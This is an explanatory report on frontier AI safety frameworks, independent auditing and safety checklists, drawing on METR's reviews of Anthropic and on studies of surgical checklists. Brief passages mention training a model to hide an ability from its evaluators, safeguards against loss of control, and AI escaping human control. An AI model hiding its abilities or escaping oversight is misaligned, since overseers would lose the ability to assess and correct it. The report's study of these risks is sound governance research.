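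The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

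According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In the company's favour, it explained the change at length and rejected the easier option of keeping the pledge but defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. Anthropic also says it made the change before its models reached the higher levels.

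Two weeks before the February rewrite, however, Anthropic had judged that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Its 2025 policy also had a higher threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which called for stronger safeguards than the company was using. Under the old rules, a "yes" like the one in November might have obliged the company to stop until those safeguards were ready. In checklist terms, the rewrite turned a condition for proceeding into an item the company reports on.

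### Grading the frameworks

Several outside groups have graded the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares those of twelve companies with practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It grades what companies promise, unlike STREAM, which is used to grade their reports about their tests.

The researchers scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. They gave 780 scores in all, each set at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see where they disagree.

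Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would get 51 percent. The gap between typical and best practice varied by area:

| Area | Median | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
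| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Some of the lowest scores were for finding risks that nobody has yet listed, where eight of the twelve companies scored 0 percent and the other four scored 10 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Companies did better at describing who decides on a release, with nine scoring at least 50 percent. A reader can therefore often find out who decides, but seldom what result would make that person refuse a release.

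Stelling and colleagues also found that developers had softened the wording of their frameworks between versions. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research by a rate of progress, such as twice that of 2020 to 2024, but later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Softer wording reduces that risk because it is almost impossible for a company to violate a promise that it "may consider" something.

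Several conditions also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could stop meeting it because a rival released a similar one, even though the model was as dangerous as before. A company might reasonably argue that holding back adds little safety once others have released the same capability, but if every company reasons this way, each release lowers the standard for the next one.

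The study borrows practices from nuclear power and finance that may not transfer to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of many valves, and banks have long histories of bad loans, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this objection, calling their criteria aspirational and suggesting that AI risk analysis may need methods that don't yet exist. The objection is much weaker for governance, because an internal auditor or a risk committee doesn't need failure statistics. Companies in the study have already adopted many governance practices, which is why the best scores for governance combine to 75 percent.

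The scores are also limited evidence about safety, because a company can ignore a good framework or take more care than it publicly promises. The low percentages partly reflect the choice of scale. Anthropic's 34 percent is for the version of its framework that still contained the pledge to pause. The authors, who were all at the nonprofit SaferAI, disclose that it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

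### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

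The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Thresholds were still rarely numerical, and OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers. The index also reports that no company had run a trial with people, like the one with novices described above, on any flagship model the index covered.

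The institute campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A reader who opposes such a ban would leave that indicator out. The framework grades don't depend directly on that indicator, but they aren't independent of the earlier study, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence. Their agreement that thresholds are vague is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. The reviewers did assign their own grades, though, and could take the February rewrite into account.

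### Conditions for much more capable systems

Two other proposals concern systems that developers may build later, and describe what a developer would need to have in place by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superhuman AI, wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017 and published it in 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Yudkowsky grades the project instead of the model, at levels that include "token", "improving" and "adequate". Keeping strangers out of the building counts only as token security, while adequate security means that even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code quietly.

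An assessor could check some of the six dimensions now:

| Dimension | What the project needs | Could an assessor test it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Leaders who deserve to control the technology | Legal control, yes; how they would use it, no |
| Research closure | The ability to keep dangerous discoveries secret | Mostly, from publication rules and access records |
| Security | Protection against theft, including by governments | Against ordinary attackers, yes; against the best state hackers, only in part |
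| Common good | A credible commitment to everyone's benefit | Charters and voting rights, yes; motives, no |
| Alignment mindset | People who expect the problem to be hard, look for flaws in their own plans and have real authority | Authority, yes; quality of judgement, no |
| Resources | Enough staff and computing power to stay well ahead of less careful projects | Resources, yes; the size of the lead, only roughly |

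Yudkowsky would probably be least willing to drop the dimensions that are hardest to test, such as whether a project's leaders are trustworthy. If they aren't, excellent security would protect something the project shouldn't have.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that secrecy makes everything else about a project harder to check. Outsiders have to take its alignment work on trust, and people who wrongly believe themselves trustworthy would rate themselves highly. A few outside reviewers with clearance could reduce the problem, but they would need the power to publish an unfavourable conclusion even if the evidence stayed secret.

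*The Checklist*, a 2024 piece by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, lists what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to achieve, in three stages, for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. In the first stage, before AI can transform the economy, the developer has to stay close to the frontier, learn to make early versions of transformative AI behave as intended, improve its security and tests, and prepare to pause or withdraw a model. In the second, AI systems do much of the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman thinks the largest decisions should no longer rest with one private company.

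Several items from the first stage can be tested now. A developer can hire people to attack its filters. It can train a model to hide an ability and see whether its evaluators notice. It can also rehearse a withdrawal, much as the hospital rehearsed its fallback for C5, by taking a model out of one product for a day and recording what breaks and how much money it loses. The later items are much harder to test because they concern systems far more capable than any that exist today, and success in aligning present models may not carry over. When AI systems do the safety research, the developer will need some way to check work that its staff may not fully understand.

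Staying close to the frontier is the most criticized item. It requires a company to keep competing in a race it fears, and reviewers for the 2026 index described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. Bowman argues that a company needs access to the most capable models to do useful research on their safety. That is plausible, but it makes preparing to pause more important, because a company that must stay near the frontier will always have a reason not to stop. Since February, Anthropic has had no pledge that would require it to pause, even if it has prepared to.

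## Who should check the answers, and how independent must they be?

Frontier developers mostly write their own conditions and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The hospital has one more safeguard, because only a safety officer from outside the project can close an item. But the officer works for the hospital and might report to the same medical director who wants to launch the assistant. Whether the officer is independent enough depends on what the officer checks and who can influence the result.

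### What a verifier does

Before seeing any results, the officer first agrees in writing with the project team on what to check and which criteria to use. The scope is the six conditions as they apply to the four-language launch. It excludes the other two languages, as well as privacy and security, which the hospital's list never covered. The criteria are the thresholds and evidence in the specification. The officer also reserves the right to add tests, because otherwise the team could avoid an awkward question by leaving it out of the specification.

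Next, the officer confirms that the tested version is the one patients will use. For files the hospital holds, such as the instructions to the model and the filter settings, the officer can compare hashes (short codes computed from a file that change if anything in the file does). The supplier runs the model, so to confirm the model's version the officer has to rely on the version name in the supplier's records and on a contract that forbids unannounced updates.

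Outside evaluators of frontier models also have to rely on the developer for some facts. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR evaluated it and gave the company an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. That confidence still depended partly on OpenAI answering truthfully.

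The officer then examines the evidence. Six items are easy to check in full, but a longer checklist may require a sample. Suppose a list has 60 yes answers, six of which the evidence doesn't support. A random sample of ten has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 20 has a 92 percent chance. If only one answer is wrong, a sample of ten has a 17 percent chance of catching it. A verifier should therefore check every gate, sample only the other items, and choose the sample after the team has submitted its answers.

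Answers that barely passed also need a full check. The answer to C2 changed to yes with one error in 473 drafts, the most errors the test allowed. A second error would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.3 percent and change the answer back to partial. So the officer asks a pharmacist with no part in the project to mark all 473 drafts again, without seeing the first marks.

The officer also reruns some tests, preferably on messages the team has never seen, because reviewing old evidence won't reveal whether the original test messages were unusually easy. A hundred new emergencies are too few to show that the assistant misses fewer than 1 percent, but they can expose a badly wrong result. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1 percent would miss four or more of the hundred less than 2 percent of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 5 percent would do so about 74 percent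 of the time.

Interviews cover what the files leave out. The log for C4 lists an approver for every reply, but a nurse might admit to approving drafts without reading them at the end of a long shift. The officer should talk to nurses without their manager present. It is better to ask them what happened on the last busy night than whether they follow the procedure.

If the officer and the team disagree about an answer, the record should give both views and the reasons for them. Otherwise the official who makes the decision sees only the answer that prevailed. METR (2026) similarly published two reviews of part of a risk report by Anthropic, one of the report as received and one that allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that people read the first.

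The officer's report ends by stating its limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, do this well in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They explain that their review was fairly lightweight, that they based it solely on the company's internal report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change, but readers can take the veto into account.

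### Method, management and money

A verifier can be independent in its method, management and finances. It is independent in method if it produces some evidence of its own. If the officer only recounted the doctors' marks for C1, any flaw in the choice of messages would carry over into the recount. A verifier is independent in management if nobody with a stake in the result can direct it, or edit or suppress its report. It is financially independent if it earns the same whatever the answer is.

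| Who checks | Method | Management | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project team (self-assessment) | No | No | No |
| Internal audit | Yes, if the auditors run their own tests | Partly, if they report to the board | No; the company pays them and may give them shares |
| Paid outside assessor | Depends on the access in the contract | Mostly, unless the contract gives the developer control over publication | Weak; the developer can hire someone else next time |
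| Licensed or public body | Depends on its powers and skills | Yes, from the developer, though perhaps not from the government | Yes if taxes or a levy fund it; less so if its clients do |

Internal auditors check other employees' work and usually report to a board committee instead of to the managers they check. They know the business and can see confidential material without months of negotiation, so they often find problems that an outsider would miss. The hospital's safety officer has a similar role but would be more independent if the board, rather than the medical director, decided the officer's pay and promotion.

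Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A company's employees can't meet that standard, and neither can its own software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may catch errors with little effort, but it counts as self-assessment because Anthropic trained Claude.

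A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. A government inspector may have no financial stake and still only read the developer's documents, while a well-paid consultant may run excellent new tests. For a low-risk system, an internal audit with some independence of method is probably enough. The other two kinds matter more as the possible harm grows, because the pressure to approve the system tends to grow with the money at stake.

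### A trial of outside assurance

Little published evidence exists on how outside checks work in practice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University and tried on two real systems. They call it assurance instead of auditing, following accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them.

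The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of the communities that the system affects. An interview protocol has questions for each role about every stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through monitoring after launch. A separate chart of responsibilities helps the assessor decide which stages to discuss with whom. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents.

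A "maturity matrix" then divides each stage into subcategories and grades the process and the outcome of each separately, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One subcategory is whether the system suits the way the organisation works. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the old way is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. A team could therefore consult everyone and get a good grade for process but still get the lowest grade for outcome.

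The descriptions of the grades include phrases such as "mostly fits" and "some room for improvement", which leave room for disagreement. All subcategories have the same weight. From the grades, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor didn't have enough access to evaluate the system |
| 2 | Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations |
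| 3 | Access was adequate and the system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice |
| 4 | Access was adequate and the system meets best practice |

A separate rating for inadequate access is useful because, without one, an assessor who has seen half the files must either judge the system on that half or publish nothing. In both cases, a developer can benefit from withholding evidence. The assessor should also state what was missing and why, since a company delayed by legal review would otherwise get the same rating as one hiding evidence.

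The first system was a tool that labelled business documents at a private company with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the tool, which the company had already decommissioned. The interviews suggest two reasons for that decision. Leaders wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody adequately consulted the people whose daily work the tool was meant to support, so the team ended up, in one designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for".

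The second was a system for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them users. One user had wanted concrete information about how the model's output affected people downstream but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and people struggled to remember old decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, the best time may be at the start, before anyone has built much. That is good advice for saving money, but an assessment at the start can't verify the system the organisation eventually deploys.

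The researchers then presented the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at car companies and one was a director at a nonprofit. They mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. One lawyer couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment, partly because internal teams know the business better.

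A trial this small can't show that outside assurance makes systems safer, and Kim and colleagues describe it as exploratory. They designed the method, applied it, revised it between the two systems, and found the experts through their own contacts. Most importantly, they didn't collect data, performance records or documentation for either system, so they tested the interviews but not the half of the method that examines outcomes. On a strict reading of their own scale, both systems should have scored 1. They also didn't have two assessors grade the same system separately, so it is unknown how often assessors would agree.

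Part of the funding came from a university centre that the accounting firm PwC sponsors. PwC sells assurance services and would benefit if they became standard for AI. The public standards institute NIST also contributed.

### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. One may have spent a week with a chatbot, and the other three months inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

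| Level | How far the auditor relies on the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily; conclusions are mainly about one system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less; the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again; the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
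| AAL-4 | Very little; the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with dangerous pathogens. At AAL-1, an auditor might attack the filters on a system that the developer provides and read the developer's test results. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and find out whether employees use a version without filters. At AAL-3, the auditor might take records directly from the developer's computers instead of accepting extracts. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the developer wasn't hiding another model, which could mean accounting for all its computing power.

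The third and fourth levels are therefore research goals that an organisation can't ask for in a contract today. Brundage and colleagues want developers and governments to fund pilots. They also want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions stops being true. The expiry field in the hospital's specification works in much the same way.

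The level describes the audit, not the system. A developer could get a very bad result from an AAL-2 audit, and an AAL-1 audit could give a good result but miss a serious problem that the auditor wasn't able to see. A company that advertises its level without the findings would be misleading its customers.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including the evaluator Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Contributors didn't have to endorse every claim.

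### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and its access improved over the year. In the February report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, was poorly framed and offered response options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, even though no was the reassuring answer.

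METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. This independence of method made a practical difference, because without those tests METR could have told readers that the argument was weak but not whether the risk was low. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before being able to automate all of it.

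By August, this possibility had become the central question. Anthropic said publicly in its new report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, judged that the public wording understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

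Readers couldn't have discovered this from the public report, because every word of it could be true even if it left out the most important qualification. METR still agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

The review was part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

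METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

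An outsider can do little to check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

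These terms are considerably better than the veto that Anthropic held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published two weeks earlier. But readers still have few means of testing the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different estimate.

In late November, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

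Keeping the evidence secret has a reasonable purpose if publishing it would help competitors speed up too. But that is a much weaker reason to withhold it from people other than the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary. A second outside expert could also read the full report and publish only whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

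It is hard to know how much the investigation influenced Anthropic. Five days after METR published it, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But Cotra points out that the week before that announcement, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Where the United States stands

No general federal law requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making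 the framework binding.

For now, the companies enforce it themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

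The accord builds on the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, under which seven companies agreed in 2023 to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The accord also covers how a company controls and audits itself, which matters because testing a model won't reveal that managers ignored the result.

As Anthropic describes the pledge, companies will partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a company has kept to stated criteria, but an evaluator may only measure what a model can do. A company could perhaps satisfy the pledge by having an outside group test one model for one risk, without anybody checking whether the company follows its own safety policy. Two weeks after signing, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.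 Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services and so has a commercial interest in good relations with developers.

Licensing would put more distance between the developer and the verifier. Fathom, a US nonprofit, advocates "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and the licensed bodies would work out how to test for them. A government could withdraw the licence of a body that approved unsafe systems. (One of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* works at Fathom.)

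SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, similarly proposed letting developers choose to have a designated private body certify their models, in return for some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend heavily on how closely the state supervised the certifiers.

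### Objections and possible remedies

Voluntary promises let a company call almost anyone independent. Anthropic's standard rules out shareholders and financial dependence, but another company could choose a looser one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. These rules are easy to check, but they would reduce the supply of assessors, since many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that builds them.

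The developer usually pays the people who check its answers, which can make them less independent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation.

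Another remedy is to change who chooses and pays the assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to claim falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the change in payment. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model, but the incentives are similar enough that a central fund is worth trying.

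Refusing payment, as METR does, only partly frees an evaluator from dependence on the companies it reviews. METR discloses that AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. A company that disliked a review could grant less access next time. METR therefore has an incentive to stay on good terms with these companies, and only a legal right to access would remove that incentive.

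Even a fully independent assessor can examine too little. A developer might commission a rigorous test of its public chatbot but not of its riskiest model, which is used only inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits, taken together, to cover the organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want auditors to be able to widen the scope when they find something. The hospital officer's right to add tests serves the same purpose on a smaller scale.

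The shortage of qualified people will probably take longest to fix. METR's investigation took roughly 27 person-weeks to answer essentially one question about one company. Doing the same at all six signatories of the accord would take about three person-years, and repeating it every three to six months, as often as Anthropic publishes risk reports, would take six to thirteen full-time people. They would need to understand AI research and be willing to turn down the salary and shares that AI developers offer. Training, accreditation and automating routine checks should help. Governments could also require full audits only for the most dangerous uses and accept internal audits for the rest.

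Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more fundamental objection that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants companies to publish more evidence so that a wider group of researchers can develop the standards. Her employer, METR, could expect more work if auditing became compulsory, so the objection runs against its apparent interest.

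The objection is strong for the largest questions, such as whether a developer could lose control of a model, but weaker for ordinary claims. METR didn't need a theory of AI control to notice that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and the hospital's officer doesn't need one to find an unread draft. Auditors can start with claims like these and mark the larger ones "unknown". If they conclude from an audit of the smaller claims that the whole system is safe, people may take risks they would have avoided without an audit.

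## Do checklists improve safety, and what can a fully passed one miss?

Independent verification makes it more likely that a checklist's answers are true, but it doesn't show whether true answers make anyone safer. Almost nobody has studied that question for AI. The best evidence comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths and complications.

### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

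Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, each until discharge or for 30 days. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

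Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader for the project, support from its management, training, and feedback on its own weak points. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else may have improved at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to make that less likely. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). The result remained when the analysis accounted for whether an observer was in the room, but that doesn't rule the effect out.

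The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. But at one hospital that share stayed at 94 percent, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better compliance with those steps can't explain that drop, which may have come from the new team briefings, the attention of being studied, or partly from chance.

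A much larger test came from Ontario, which began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the checklist with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it almost certainly didn't halve deaths.

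### Why the results differ

One explanation is that many Ontario surgeons didn't really use the checklist. Reported compliance was at least 98 percent after June 2010, but the figures came from the hospitals themselves. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health said the checklist likely failed because it wasn't really used. Leape cited a British study that observed 55 percent compliance with the checks before surgery and 9 percent with those after it. He also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear.

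Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients, but not for patients whose teams completed only part of it. Teams probably skip steps most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection explains much of the difference. The result is therefore weaker evidence against partly completed checklists than it seems.

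The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. Hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it, whereas the Ontario study included nearly every hospital in the province. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, too, since about 61 percent had same-day surgery, compared with about 10 percent in the 2009 study. But deaths didn't fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either.

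A randomised trial should help decide between these explanations. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one after another, in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. The death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that drop could have been due to chance.

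*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial because the groups had different mixes of surgery and because the main results exclude operations in which the team didn't complete the checklist. The exclusion matters little, since complications fell by 8.4 percentage points with it and by 7.5 points without it. The different mix is a stronger objection, because orthopaedic surgery made up 33 percent of operations before the checklist and 55 percent after, but the effect remained after statistical adjustment.

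It is still unclear how the checklist works. A later analysis of one of the Norwegian hospitals, *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), found that surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent. Teams gave antibiotics before the incision in 63 percent of operations, up from 55 percent, and used warming blankets in 42 percent, up from 35 percent. If each measure prevents as many infections as the analysis suggests, a rough calculation shows that these two changes would have reduced infections by about 12 percent. Infections fell by about half, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

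Pooling the studies doesn't remove these doubts. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses that all found fewer complications and roughly a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist. But confidence in all three was "critically low" under AMSTAR 2, and most of the studies they pooled were observational. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, cite a more encouraging result from Scotland, where deaths fell by a relative 36.6 percent, but Scotland was also running a wider patient-safety programme at the time.

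The surgical checklist probably prevents some complications when teams use all of it, though perhaps fewer than the first study suggested. Ontario may be the closer comparison for AI. Its government required hospitals to report on their use of the checklist, and they reported almost perfect compliance, but patients did only about as well as before.

### What exists for AI

No published study appears to have measured whether AI systems that pass a deployment checklist do less harm than systems that never went through one. Research so far has examined how people use checklists and what they think of them.

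In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues interviewed practitioners and then designed a fairness checklist with them in a series of workshops. Forty-eight people from 12 technology companies took part. Most of their companies had no formal process for fairness, so problems came to light when someone happened to notice one and was willing to press the issue. Participants hoped that a checklist would let them raise a concern without being "labeled a troublemaker". One had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users, where teams used to launch products despite known problems and now delay the launch.

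Several participants in Madaio and colleagues' study feared that teams would tick boxes without thinking, or game any numerical threshold. The researchers therefore left thresholds out of the checklist and instead asked teams to "scrutinize" a design or define their own fairness criteria. Items like these are useful as reminders, but they don't set a standard that a system must meet before it is deployed. The fear of gaming is still reasonable, and is a reason to have someone outside the team check the result.

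A general checklist may also need a lot of adaptation. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist, because resources written for every use can lack the detail a particular team needs.

Machine-learning conferences have much more experience with checklists because they require researchers to complete one when submitting a paper. EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, published the checklists for its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 papers (15.5 percent) had contradictory answers, for example that the researchers used no datasets or software but had documented them. (The abstract gives 6 percent.) Researchers are supposed to explain a "no" answer,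 but 44.9 percent of the explanations were blank or had ten words or fewer.

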